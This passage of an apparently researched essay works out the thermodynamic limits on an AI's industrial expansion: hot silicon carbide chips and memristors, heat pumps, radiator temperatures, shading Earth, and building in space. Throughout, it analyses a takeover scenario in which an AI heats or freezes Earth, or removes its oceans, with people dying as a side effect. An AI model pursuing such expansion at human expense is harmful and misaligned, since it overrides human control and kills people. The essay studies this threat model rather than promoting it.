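Larger circuits have been less durable. The next generation of chips was about five times as complex, but by 2020 none of them had lasted 1,000 hours at 500 °C. A chip with 992 bits of permanent data read them all correctly at that temperature for about 200 hours, then began to make errors. Every 120-bit rewritable memory chip made errors.

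NASA has since designed two more generations. Neudeck, Adams and colleagues simulated both at 500 °C in *Design and Simulation of Improved Future Generation 4H-SiC JFET-R Integrated Circuits*. In the later one, Generation 13, a chip five millimetres square would hold 1,024 bits of rewritable memory and use a third of a watt. A complete 16-bit microprocessor would also fit on one chip and use 0.15 watts. These predictions come from approximate models, and the engineers still had to check them against finished chips.

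Gallium nitride has a slightly wider band gap than silicon carbide, and its electrons can move faster, so circuits made from it could run faster at high temperatures. Laboratories have operated gallium nitride transistors at around 500 °C. But in *Silicon Carbide Electronics and Sensors*, NASA describes its silicon carbide chips as the only ones in the world to have run stably for thousands of hours at that temperature.

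### Memory at 600 °C and above

Flash memory, which most phones and servers use for storage, rarely works reliably above 200 °C. It stores data as trapped electrons, which escape more easily when hot.

Pradhan, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Stable Ferroelectric Non-Volatile Memory at > 500 °C*, used aluminium scandium nitride instead. This material is ferroelectric, which means its atoms can settle in two arrangements with opposite electric polarisation, and a voltage pulse switches them between the two. The polarisation affects how easily current passes through the device, so a small test current can read the stored bit. The material remains ferroelectric above 1,000 °C.

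The devices switched at temperatures up to 600 °C and needed less than 15 volts there, which silicon carbide circuits can supply. At 500 °C, they survived a million reads and kept their data for more than six hours. The work appeared in *Nature Electronics* in 2024. *Materials for High Temperature Digital Electronics* (2024), a review, reports that the devices lasted more than 60 hours at 600 °C, but Zhao and colleagues report six hours and about a thousand writes. The review also describes memories that combine the same material with gallium nitride and work at 400 °C.

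*Al0.68Sc0.32N/SiC based metal-ferroelectric-semiconductor capacitors operating up to 1000 °C* (He, 2024) describes a simpler device, a capacitor made from aluminium scandium nitride on silicon carbide. A capacitor is only one part of a memory, but this one shows that the nitride can work directly on the semiconductor NASA uses for its high-temperature circuits.

The best result for a rewritable memory device is more recent. Zhao and colleagues, led by Joshua Yang of the University of Southern California, built a memristor, which stores data as electrical resistance. Its 7.5-nanometre layer of hafnium oxide lies between tungsten and graphene, a sheet form of carbon. A voltage pulls oxygen out of part of the oxide and leaves a conducting thread, and the opposite voltage breaks the thread.

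At 700 °C, the device kept its data for more than 50 hours and survived more than a billion writes. Pulses of 30 nanoseconds could switch it. The researchers stopped at 700 °C because their equipment couldn't go higher.

Earlier versions of the device, which used platinum in place of graphene, failed because tungsten atoms spread through the oxide to the other side and left the device permanently on. Tungsten sticks less well to graphene, which greatly slows this process.

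The voltage needed to switch the memristor fell by about half between room temperature and 700 °C, because heat helps the thread to form and break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hot memristors may therefore use less energy per operation than cool ones, which would be the best possible case for an AI with limited radiator area. But the circuits that send the pulses and read the results would also have to work at 700 °C, or connect to the hot memory from somewhere cooler.

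A working memory that rewrote the same cell a million times a second would use up a billion writes in 17 minutes. The device would suit data that a computer reads often and seldom changes, such as the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. Zhao and colleagues made an array of 32 by 32 devices and tested the 32 on its diagonal, of which 26 worked. That yield is promising for a first attempt, but the array is far smaller than the memory of the H100, which holds 80 gigabytes, or about 640 billion bits.

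### Surviving heat and computing in it

The table compares the H100 with NASA's Generation 13 design. The H100's size and speed figures come from TechPowerUp, and the silicon carbide figures come from the simulations by Neudeck, Adams and colleagues.

| | H100 | Silicon carbide, Generation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 87 °C | 500 °C |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 98 million | About 250, counting memory cells only |
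| Speed | Clock of up to 1,755 MHz | Three-gate ring oscillator at 0.27 MHz |
| Energy | 7 × 10⁻¹³ J per 16-bit addition or multiplication | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ J per switch of one gate |

The H100 has about 400,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre. Its clock is 6,500 times as fast as the silicon carbide oscillator, and a signal usually passes through many gates in each clock cycle, so the real difference in speed is larger.

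The energy figures matter most for an AI with limited radiator area. A silicon carbide gate in this design uses up to 0.12 milliwatts and takes about 0.6 microseconds to switch, or about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per switch. That is about a hundred times the energy the H100 uses for a complete 16-bit multiplication. If the multiplication takes 256 single-bit steps, each needing at least one gate, the silicon carbide chip would use at least 27,000 times as much energy as the H100.

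A radiator at 500 °C sheds 21 times as much heat as one at 87 °C. If each radiator were as hot as its chips, an AI that replaced its H100s with these silicon carbide chips would get less than a thousandth as much computing from each square metre, and would need far more chips to do it.

Much of this gap exists because so little work has gone into hot electronics. The NASA design has transistor gates three micrometres long, a size silicon manufacturers moved beyond in the 1980s. Neudeck, Adams and colleagues kept that length because silicon carbide layers still vary too much for smaller gates to be a safe choice, and they expect to shrink the gates as the material improves. They also made Generation 13 slower than its predecessor to reduce its power use.

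Suppose an AI could make silicon carbide chips as refined as today's silicon, with negligible leakage and a voltage that rises in proportion to absolute temperature. Going from 87 to 500 °C would raise switching energy 4.6 times and the heat shed by each square metre of radiator 21 times, so each square metre would support about 4.6 times as much computing. But the AI would have to rebuild the chip industry around a different material and find wires and insulators that last for years at 500 °C. Alternatively, it could keep its silicon processors at 87 °C and use heat pumps to move their waste heat to a hotter radiator, if the pumps didn't use too much power.

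## Cool chips, hot radiators and the best operating temperature

A heat pump moves heat from a colder place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does when it moves heat from food into a warm kitchen. With heat pumps, an AI could keep silicon processors at 77 °C and still run its radiators at several hundred degrees. But the pumps need electricity, and a power plant makes less electricity from the same fuel when it releases its waste heat at a higher temperature. Because of these effects, there is a best temperature for the radiators, which depends mainly on how hot the power plant's heat source is.

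### What pumping heat costs

*Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026) describes a heat pump that takes heat from a data centre's cooling water at 50 to 60 °C and delivers it at about 100 °C to equipment that captures carbon dioxide from the air. A liquid refrigerant at low pressure boils as it absorbs heat from the water. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter. The vapour then condenses and gives up its heat at the higher temperature. A valve lowers the liquid's pressure, which cools it enough to absorb heat from the water and boil again.

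The least work the compressor can do follows from entropy. Heat *Q* leaving a chip at temperature *T*_chip takes entropy *Q*/*T*_chip with it. The pump cannot destroy entropy, so it has to deliver at least that much to the radiator. The radiator receives the chip's heat plus the pump's work *W*, which gives

(*Q* + *W*)/*T*_radiator ≥ *Q*/*T*_chip.

Each joule of heat moved therefore takes at least

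*T*_radiator/*T*_chip − 1

joules of work. Lifting heat from 55 to 100 °C takes at least 0.14 joules per joule. A real pump needs more, partly because its refrigerant has to boil below the temperature of the water and condense above the temperature of the equipment it heats.

Suppose an AI keeps its chips at 350 K and uses a heat pump to run its radiator at 600 K. Pumping each joule of chip heat takes at least 0.71 joules of work, and the radiator must emit all 1.71 joules. An ideal radiator at 600 K emits 7,348 watts per square metre, of which at most 4,290 watts is chip heat and the other 3,060 watts is heat added by the pump. Without a pump, the radiator could be no hotter than the chips and would remove at most 851 watts per square metre. A pump at half the ideal efficiency, which needs twice the minimum work, would still allow the radiator to remove about 3,030 watts of chip heat per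 square metre, 3.6 times as much as without a pump.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a radiator at 400 K emits 1.71 times as much heat as one at 350 K, but warns that this helps only if the chips stay within their limits. That warning applies to direct cooling. If energy is plentiful, heat pumps can keep the radiator hotter than the chips can tolerate. With an ideal pump, each square metre of radiator can remove σ*T*³_radiator*T*_chip watts of chip heat, which grows with the cube of the radiator's temperature.

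Cool chips with heat pumps might do better than chips built to run hot. Silicon carbide chips as refined as today's silicon would support about 4.6 times as much computing per square metre of radiator at 500 °C as silicon does at 87 °C. Silicon kept at 87 °C, with its heat pumped to a radiator at 500 °C, would support 9.9 times as much as silicon without a pump if the pump were ideal, and 6.5 times as much if the pump were half as efficient. An AI with good heat pumps would have little reason to rebuild the chip industry around a new material.

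### Pumps that engineers have designed

Most design work on heat pumps for hot radiators is for spacecraft and Moon bases, where the surroundings can be too hot for direct cooling. *Lunar Base Heat Pump* starts from the problem that radiators on the Moon cannot shed heat directly at a temperature that suits life support. An AI with cool chips on a hot Earth would have the same problem.

*Moderate Temperature Control Technology for a Lunar Base*, by Swanson, Sridhar and Gottmann, looks for the radiator temperature that minimizes the cooling system's total mass. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the heat pump has to do more work. The lightest systems weighed about 6,000 kilograms for 100 kilowatts of cooling, or 60 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev's radiator for an orbital data centre weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt and uses no heat pump.

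*Nuclear Thermo-Electric Thruster* (2024) proposes a much hotter design. A compressor heats helium, which flows through a 10-square-metre radiator and then expands and cools in a turbine. In the mildest case, the loop removes 12.7 kilowatts from equipment at 300 K and uses 5.6 kilowatts of electricity. In a second case, it removes 67 kilowatts, nearly as much as the space station's main cooling system, but uses 101. In the most extreme case, it removes 351 kilowatts and uses 1,186. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the radiator would average about 424 K, 738 K and 1,283 K in these three cases.

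These figures come within a few per cent of the thermodynamic minimum because they assume a compressor and turbine without losses. In the 67-kilowatt case, the compressor would need about 2.4 megawatts and the turbine would return about 2.3 megawatts, so even small losses matter. If the turbine recovered 95% of the ideal work, the helium would leave the turbine at about 309 K, warmer than the equipment, so the loop would not cool it at that flow rate.

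Refrigerants that boil and condense avoid most of this problem because they carry far more heat for each joule of compression. Water could work as the refrigerant between 350 and 600 K, but the compressor would have to compress steam from about 0.4 bar to more than 120 bar, probably in several stages. The radiators are closer to existing technology. *Loop Heat Pipe Radiator Trade Study for the 300-550K Temperature Range* (2005) found that water was the best working fluid at the hot end of that range, in panels that move heat by evaporation and condensation without a compressor.

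Some designers turn to a heat pump only after a simpler design proves inadequate. *Powering the Space Elevator* (2026) describes a cable-climbing vehicle with a radiator sized to shed 160 kilowatts at 200 °C, the highest temperature its coolant was thought to tolerate. The design left out the waste heat from the motor electronics and solar cells, so the radiator is too small. The proposed remedy is a refrigeration loop that would make the radiator hotter while returning cooled fluid to the machinery, but nobody has worked out the radiator's mechanical details.

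Chips that depend on a pump also need protection in case it stops. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* considers a 25-kilogram computing module that still produces 5 kilowatts of heat after losing its cooling. The module warms by 0.4 degrees a second, so a margin of 25 degrees lasts about a minute. An AI could cut the power automatically, but if the surroundings were at 600 K, heat would keep leaking in after the chips were off, so the AI would also need good insulation and spare pumps.

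### Why colder chips save nothing at the Landauer limit

If pumps can hold chips at 350 K next to a radiator at 600 K, they can also hold the chips at 100 K. This looks attractive because the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is lower at lower temperatures. The idea came up on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in a debate over Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*. Cannell argues that the human brain is close to several physical limits on computing.

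John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that Cannell had estimated temperatures from the radiation law. Wentworth pointed out that brains and chips lose heat by touching something cooler, and that a builder could pump liquid nitrogen through a computer. Cannell replied that moving the heat takes extra energy. Wentworth agreed, and judged that the energy saved and the energy spent on cooling come to "roughly a wash". A computer at a tenth of the original temperature could use a tenth of the power, but pumping its heat back up to the original temperature would take nine times that reduced power, so the total would be the same as before.

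With an ideal pump, the wash is exact for any pair of temperatures, as it was for the 300 K chip and 600 K radiator earlier. The total energy per erased bit is

*kT*_chip ln 2 × [1 + (*T*_radiator/*T*_chip − 1)] = *kT*_radiator ln 2.

The chip's temperature cancels out, which is why *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, states the Landauer limit with the temperature of the environment. The physicist Jess Riedel applies the same reasoning to the brain in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*. He takes the relevant temperature to be that of the skull and blood, even if the air outside is colder, because the brain's entropy has to leave through them. The relevant temperature for an AI is that of its radiators, since its entropy has to leave through those.

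With an ideal heat pump, chip temperature also makes no difference to the total energy used by machines that need a fixed multiple of the Landauer energy. Present chips do not behave this way, so for them chip temperature can matter. For each joule of chip heat, the chip and an ideal pump together use about 1% less energy when the chip's absolute temperature is 1% higher. Warming the chip therefore saves energy as long as its energy per operation rises by less than 1%.

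The formula that Price and colleagues fitted to their measurements of the Nvidia K20 puts this point at about 82 °C. With a heat pump at half the ideal efficiency and a radiator at 600 K, the best chip temperature is about 97 °C. Both are well below the roughly 160 °C that the formula gives when the chip and radiator warm together. An AI with heat pumps therefore has less reason to run its chips as hot as they can tolerate.

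Cooling a chip could save energy overall if its voltage were lowered too. If voltage falls in proportion to temperature, switching energy falls with the square of the temperature, while the work needed to pump away each joule of heat rises more slowly. Cooling such a chip from 350 to 175 K would halve its total energy use, including pumping, with an ideal heat pump. In practice, small differences between transistors limit how far the voltage can fall.

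### How a hot radiator weakens the power plant

So far the electricity has come from nowhere. If it comes from fission or fusion, a heat engine usually has to produce it. The engine takes in heat at the source temperature, the temperature at which the plant's heat source delivers heat to the engine. It turns some of the heat into work and rejects the rest at a lower temperature. Its efficiency is at most

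1 − *T*/*T*_s,

where *T* is the temperature at which it rejects heat and *T*_s is the source temperature. With a source at 900 K, an ideal engine converts two thirds of the heat into electricity if it rejects the rest at 300 K, but only one third if it rejects it at 600 K.

The electricity turns into heat too, once the chips and pumps have used it. If everything leaves through the same fixed area, each square metre has to radiate all the heat that the source supplies to it, so in a steady state the source can supply σ*T*⁴ watts. The electricity per square metre is then

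*P* = σ*T*⁴(1 − *T*/*T*_s) = σ(*T*⁴ − *T*⁵/*T*_s).

It peaks where the derivative is zero:

4*T*³ − 5*T*⁴/*T*_s = 0, so *T* = (4/5)*T*_s.

At this temperature an ideal engine is 20% efficient. Warming the radiator by another 1% would let the source supply 4% more heat but would also lower the engine's efficiency by 4%, to 19.2%, so the engine would produce no more power.

Computing at the Landauer limit peaks at a lower temperature, because each erasure takes *kT* ln 2 of electricity. The erasures per second are

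*P*/(*kT* ln 2) = σ(*T*³ − *T*⁴/*T*_s)/(*k* ln 2).

Setting the derivative to zero again gives

3*T*² − 4*T*³/*T*_s = 0, so *T* = (3/4)*T*_s.

With a 900 K heat source, electricity output peaks with radiators at 720 K, while computing peaks with radiators at 675 K, where the engine is 25% efficient.

The 3/4 rule also holds for ordinary chips at a fixed temperature if the AI has ideal heat pumps. The chips use the same energy per operation, but the total electricity needed to run them and pump their heat away rises in proportion to the radiator's temperature, just as the Landauer energy does. The table gives values per square metre of radiator for a 900 K source, ideal engines and heat pumps, and chips at 350 K.

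| Radiator temperature | Heat from the source | Electricity | Electricity left for chips | Source heat per watt of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 851 W | 520 W | 520 W | 1.6 W |
| 500 K | 3,544 W | 1,575 W | 1,103 W | 3.2 W |
| 600 K | 7,348 W | 2,449 W | 1,429 W | 5.1 W |
| 675 K | 11,800 W | 2,943 W | 1,526 W | 7.7 W |
| 720 K | 15,200 W | 3,047 W | 1,481 W | 10.3 W |
| 800 K | 23,200 W | 2,580 W | 1,129 W | 20.6 W |

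Raising the radiator temperature from 350 to 675 K multiplies the heat shed by almost 14 but the computing by only 2.9, because the engine and the pump use up most of the gain. Even with perfect machinery and a clear view of space, an AI would get much less from hot radiators than the fourth-power law alone implies.

The penalty doesn't apply to power that reaches Earth as electricity. If satellites collected the power and beamed it down, their waste heat would stay in space, and radiators on Earth would have to shed only the energy that arrived. Computing would then increase with the cube of the radiator's temperature until materials failed, rather than peaking at 3/4 of the source temperature.

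### How hot real power plants run

The source temperature is limited by what the solid walls and coolant that carry heat to the engine can survive, even if the heat comes from a fusion plasma at more than 100 million degrees. Most of today's nuclear reactors heat water to about 325 °C, while sodium-cooled reactors reach about 550 °C. Designs for power plants in space go higher. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) puts the best source temperature for these plants at 800 to 900 °C and describes a turbine that took in potassium vapour at 816 °C.

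The next table applies the two rules to these temperatures. The last column compares the power left for 350 K chips when the radiators run at the best temperature with the power left when they run at 350 K, again assuming ideal engines and pumps.

| Heat source | Source temperature | Best for electricity | Best for computing | Gain over 350 K radiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled reactor | 598 K | 478 K | 449 K | 1.3 times |
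| Sodium-cooled reactor | 823 K | 658 K | 617 K | 2.4 times |
| Potassium turbine | 1,089 K | 871 K | 817 K | 4.7 times |

An AI that built many more of today's water-cooled reactors would gain almost nothing from very hot radiators. With pumps at half the ideal efficiency, the gain in the first row shrinks from 27% to about 6%. The case for hot radiators depends on better reactors. At the best radiator temperature, the power left for chips grows with the cube of the source temperature, so a source 10% hotter supports 33% more computing.

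The 3/4 rule gives a misleading radiator temperature of about 1,400 K when applied to the best gas turbines, where combustion gas enters at around 1,600 °C (1,870 K). The turbine blades survive only because cooler air flows through and over them. The gas also cools as it gives up its energy, so it is not a heat source at one fixed temperature. A reactor would have to heat the gas through solid walls, which would need to withstand at least 1,870 K.

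### What would move the optimum

Losses in the pump lower the best radiator temperature only a little but remove much of the gain from running the radiators hot. For the 900 K source and 350 K chips, a pump at half the ideal efficiency moves the optimum from 675 K to about 650 K. The chips then get about twice the power they would get with radiators at 350 K, instead of 2.9 times. An engine that achieves a fixed fraction of its ideal efficiency produces less electricity, but the best radiator temperature stays the same.

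Heat exchangers matter more. If the temperature drops by 50 degrees on the way into the engine and by another 50 on the way out to the radiator, the 900 K source behaves like one at 800 K. The optimum temperature then falls to 640 K for electricity and 600 K for computing, before counting any losses in the pump.

If a power plant's heat exchangers are very poor, a cool radiator can work better than a hot one. In *Optimal Heat Exchanger Area Distribution and Low-Temperature Heat Sink Temperature*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2021) divide a fixed area between a space power plant's two heat exchangers and its radiator. With sources at 1,050 to 1,250 K and surroundings at 200 K, they find that the plant makes the most electricity when it rejects heat at only 234 to 240 K. In their main example, the exchangers pass about 0.13 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, while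 exchangers between liquids commonly pass hundreds. The exchangers therefore need nearly all the area, and a small, cool radiator is enough. An AI with ordinary heat exchangers would be much closer to the 4/5 rule.

The best temperature is different for a thermionic converter, which makes electricity from electrons that boil off a hot metal surface and land on a cooler one. According to calculations in *Space Solar Power Review* (1988), the best temperature for the cooler surface is about half that of the hot one, or about 450 K for a 900 K source.

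Material strength limits the temperature of the heat source before it limits that of the radiator. Hot metal under load slowly stretches until it breaks, a process called creep. *Systems Definition Space Based Power Conversion*, a design study for solar power satellites with heat engines, sizes the radiator tubes to withstand 30 years of creep with a safety factor of two. At 675 K, or 402 °C, ordinary boiler steels can last for decades. The parts at 900 K need stronger alloys, and running them much hotter quickly becomes difficult.

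Space engineers already accept poor efficiency for a smaller radiator, because they have to launch every kilogram. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021) describes a reactor system that is only 12.5% efficient, so its radiator has to shed seven times as much power as the generator produces. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* reports that most designers choose potassium as the working fluid as a compromise between a light radiator, which needs hot fluid, and good engine performance.

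The machinery also needs power, and more equipment to supply it. In *Systems Definition Space Based Power Conversion*, raising the radiator pressure requires larger pumps, which need more power and therefore more solar collectors. Designers avoid this machinery when radiating area is easy to provide. The panels in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* would ideally run at 20 to 30 °C, shed about 370 watts per square metre and need no moving parts for cooling.

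On Earth the area is fixed, but an AI would still have to build and fuel the reactors. With radiators at 675 K, each watt of chip power takes 7.7 watts of source heat, nearly five times as much as at 350 K, so the same computing needs nearly five times the fuel and reactor capacity. Near the peak, raising the radiator temperature adds little computing for the extra heat. Radiators at 600 K would give 94% of the maximum computing for 62% of the heat, and radiators at 500 K would give 72% for 30%. An AI that put any value on its fuel, or on the time and material that reactors take, would run its radiators well below 3/4 of the source temperature.

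## What a hot Earth gains over building in space

Running radiators hot can take several times as much fuel for the same computing, so an AI would do it only if it had no better way to shed heat. It has at least two alternatives. It could block some of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so that Earth could radiate more heat from machines instead. It could also build in space, where each new satellite has its own radiator.

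### Shading the planet

If a shade in space blocked all the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, machines could release the same 240 watts per square metre without warming the surface. Over the whole globe, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about 6,100 times humanity's present energy use. On a sunlit Earth with oceans, machines could release only 1,100 to 1,800 times present use while the surface stayed below about 1,400 K. If the planet keeps its water, shading it therefore allows machines to use at least three times as much power as letting it heat up does.

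Heating Earth's surface gains more than shading it from sunlight if the AI first removes the water and air, because a bare surface at 600 K radiates about 30 times as much heat as shading would make room for.

The machines would have to replace the lost sunlight promptly, or the surface would freeze within months. Earth's interior supplies less than 0.1 watts per square metre, which would keep the ground at only about 35 K. A moderate freeze could suit the AI, although people outdoors would die of cold. Saturated air at −40 °C holds about a hundredth as much water vapour as it does at 15 °C, so much more of the heat from hot radiators on insulated supports would escape directly to space. The AI could then approach the fourth-power law without removing the oceans.

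A natural place for a shade this complete is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets an object keep pace with the planet. Because the Sun is a disc in the sky, the shade's full shadow would narrow on the way to Earth, so the shade would need about twice Earth's radius to cover the whole planet. Its area would be 5.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, slightly more than Earth's entire surface. Solar panels of that area would generate about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts at 20% efficiency. That is more than the machine heat that the shade would allow on Earth, so an AI that could build the shade might as well attach the computers to it.

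Mirrors on the ground would need no rockets, but they would make room for less heat from computers, because air and clouds absorb about a third of the 240 watts before it reaches the surface.

### How much more power space offers

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about a hundred million times what a black Earth at 600 K could radiate. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that output, according to Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024). To collect as much power as the 600 K planet could radiate, an AI would need collectors with about five times Earth's surface area, at Earth's distance from the Sun. It could then keep adding collectors until it ran out of sunlight or building material.

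Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture to about 3,000 times today's level, and that solar power in space could multiply this by a further billion. With enough fusion power, a bare Earth at 600 K could use 180,000 times as much energy as we use today. That is 60 times their estimate for solar power on Earth, but a tiny fraction of their estimate for space.

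An AI that relied on solar panels would run out of land before heat limited its growth. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder (2026), a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a solar system covering all of Earth's land would produce about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 300 times present energy use. Davidson and colleagues give a figure ten times higher. In both cases, most of the sunlight would have heated Earth anyway, so the panels would add little heat. Binder thinks solar could grow faster than any other power source on Earth. He considers nuclear power, which would add heat, poorly suited to very rapid growth because large plants take a long time to build, and he expects fusion plants to be slower still.

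### Why Earth would still come first

The mines, chip factories and power stations are already on Earth, and growth makes early output valuable. If industry doubles every year, a machine that helps build other machines today can lead to about a thousand machines in ten years. An AI would therefore want to use Earth's factories as soon as it had them, even if it expected to do nearly all its computing elsewhere. This is a practical form of Soares's argument that local resources save time.

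Computing in space has barely begun. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) lists launch costs, maintenance and heat removal among the obstacles. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers the cooling manageable and the price of launches a bigger obstacle in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). It estimates the current launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram. At around $100 per kilogram, orbital data centres would cost about as much as those on the ground, because solar panels in the right orbit collect three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on Earth.

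Broken chips are hard to replace in orbit. Forethought assumes that a data centre there would lose 9% of its computing capacity each year, so operators would need about 40% more launches and supporting hardware over its lifetime. In the slower of its two scenarios, rockets put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031, while companies on the ground have built perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. Both scenarios leave out AI that could transform industry, so they describe the conditions a very capable AI might start from, not how fast it could build.

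Forethought's slow scenario takes 1,095 launches. At 150 tonnes each, they would carry about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, within the range of 34 to 59 that Turyshev calculates for a complete satellite. The rocket burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant per launch, and the methane in that propellant holds roughly 330 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. A satellite of this weight would take about five months to generate as much energy as its launch used.

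Lighter equipment would generate the energy used to launch it much sooner. Binder's solar panels, designed for use on the ground, are a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. If a similar film survived in orbit and turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, it would generate its launch energy in about a day. Computers and radiators would add a lot of weight, but an AI could make them from material already in space.

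### How long a build-out in space might take

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the best-known schedule for building in space in *Eternity in six hours*. They calculate how quickly automated machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm of solar collectors, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. They assume that a third of the sunlight each collector catches becomes useful energy at the mines, and that a tenth of that energy is used to launch material into space. They also assume that half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors, and that each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit.

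On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days. They remove most of the mass in the last four years, because new collectors supply power for more mining.

The five-year processing delay accounts for nearly all of that time. A square metre of collector near Mercury's orbit would deliver about 3,000 watts after losses, so in about three days it would deliver as much energy as was used to mine and launch its material. If processing took six months and nothing else changed, the whole job would take roughly five or six years, and if it took one month, the job would take less than two years. Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions conservative, which seems fair for this delay.

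Their schedule is less conservative about waste heat. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and in their model the machines use another nine times that for processing and losses. If that energy turned into heat on the ground during the last four years of the schedule, Mercury's surface would have to be above 10,000 K to radiate it, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. The builders would have to process the rock in orbit and let the launched material carry away the heat of launching, or accept a much slower schedule. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but their listed assumptions include no limit on how fast Mercury can shed heat.

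An AI could do better than a hot Earth with a small part of the swarm. Collectors near Mercury's orbit could deliver 3.7 × 10¹⁸ watts using about 3 parts in 100 million of the planet's mass. With its surface at 600 K, Mercury could radiate away the heat from mining that much rock in a few weeks. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the swarm would pass this power level after about twenty years, most of them spent waiting for the early batches of collectors.

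Other estimates differ by much more than a factor of two. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* proposes a swarm around Mars that would generate 18.35 trillion watts within fifty years. That matches the world's energy use in 2019 but is only about one twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about a civilisation that consumes the Sun's matter as well as its light, gives 10,000 years as a conservative estimate and contrasts it with the common assumption that a superintelligence would do it within a few years.

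Estimates of industrial growth on Earth give some idea of what an AI could do once it had factories in space. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with no new breakthroughs. He uses data on how much each US industry buys from the others, and assumes that robots and AI replace human labour. With present technology, the fastest growth in his model is equivalent to doubling every seven months. The doubling time rises to about seventeen months if all the energy comes from solar electricity, because today's panels take so long to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

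Binder then designs a solar power system for speed. It uses thin panels that last one year instead of twenty-five, abundant robot labour and factories close together. This system, including its factories, could double in ten days to a month. Energy would then no longer limit growth, but industries with longer supply chains, such as chips and robots, still might. He does not rule out doubling times of several days if nanotechnology lets everything be done locally.

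Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates similar speeds using a different method. American factories have physical capital worth about twice their annual output. If AI ran them better, they might be able to make a second set of factories and robots in about a year. Costs would then fall as production grew, and the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. If it halved after every three, it would drop from a year to less than a week in about six years. Forethought takes days or weeks as a rough limit, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

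The animals show that complicated physical things can multiply this fast, but they don't show that an industry that makes chips and launches satellites could. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls such comparisons weak evidence in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It says almost nobody has worked out how long a Dyson sphere would take to build with a stated number and quality of AI workers. The only public example of this kind of analysis it can think of is Binder's work on energy. Plausible doubling times in space therefore range at least from days to years.

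### How much time the heat could save

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling the oceans among the ways an AI's industry might kill people by default. Even if this allowed the fastest growth, it might not gain the AI much time. If the AI could soon move its industry into space, a hot Earth might save it several years at most and perhaps only a few days.

A simple model can test this. Let heat allow Earth's industry to grow from power *P*_cool to power *P*_hot before it runs out of room. The number of extra doublings is

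*n* = log₂(*P*_hot/*P*_cool).

An AI that heated Earth can send 2ⁿ times as much industry into space as one that kept Earth cool. The AI that kept Earth cool would need *n* doublings in space to catch up. If industry in space doubles in a time *D*, heating Earth saves at most *n* × *D*.

The actual saving is smaller if the AI can start building in space straight away, since the extra doublings on Earth also take time. If industry also grows as fast in space as on Earth, running Earth hot saves nothing. Heat helps only if the AI must wait before it can build in space, or if industry grows more slowly there.

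Suppose the AI keeps Earth cool by limiting machine heat to 2 watts per square metre, which would warm the surface by about 1 °C and allow 50 times present energy use. A wet Earth at its ceiling of 42 watts allows 4.4 more doublings of energy use than the cool Earth, and a bare Earth at 600 K, which can shed about 7,100 watts of machine heat, allows 11.8 more. The last column shows how much the oceans would warm on average if they absorbed all the heat released by the time industry reached the 600 K level.

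| Doubling time | Most time saved, wet Earth | Most time saved, bare Earth at 600 K | Average ocean warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4 years | 11.8 years | 30 °C |
| One month | 4.4 months | 11.8 months | 2.5 °C |
| One day | 4.4 days | 11.8 days | 0.1 °C |

The sceptic's estimate of several years fits a wet Earth and doubling every year. Savings of only a few days require doubling every day, which is faster than Binder's account of the solar system allows. With his doubling time of ten days to a month, a wet Earth would save between six weeks and four and a half months. If the hourly doubling in Yudkowsky and Soares's story were also possible in space, heating Earth would save at most half a day.

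The AI would gain most from the heat if its industry grew quickly on Earth but slowly in space. The swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model doubles about 55 times, or roughly once every seven months. At that rate, an AI could save up to two and a half years by running a wet Earth at its ceiling, or up to seven years by running a bare Earth at 600 K. So the time saved depends more on how soon machines in space can make more machines than on the radiation law.

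Even these figures overstate the hot Earth's advantage. The larger saving requires a planet without exposed water, but throwing the oceans into space would take all the power that a 600 K Earth could shed for nearly 800 years. The AI could put a watertight cover over them instead, but it would have to build the cover during the few months or years that the heat was supposed to save.

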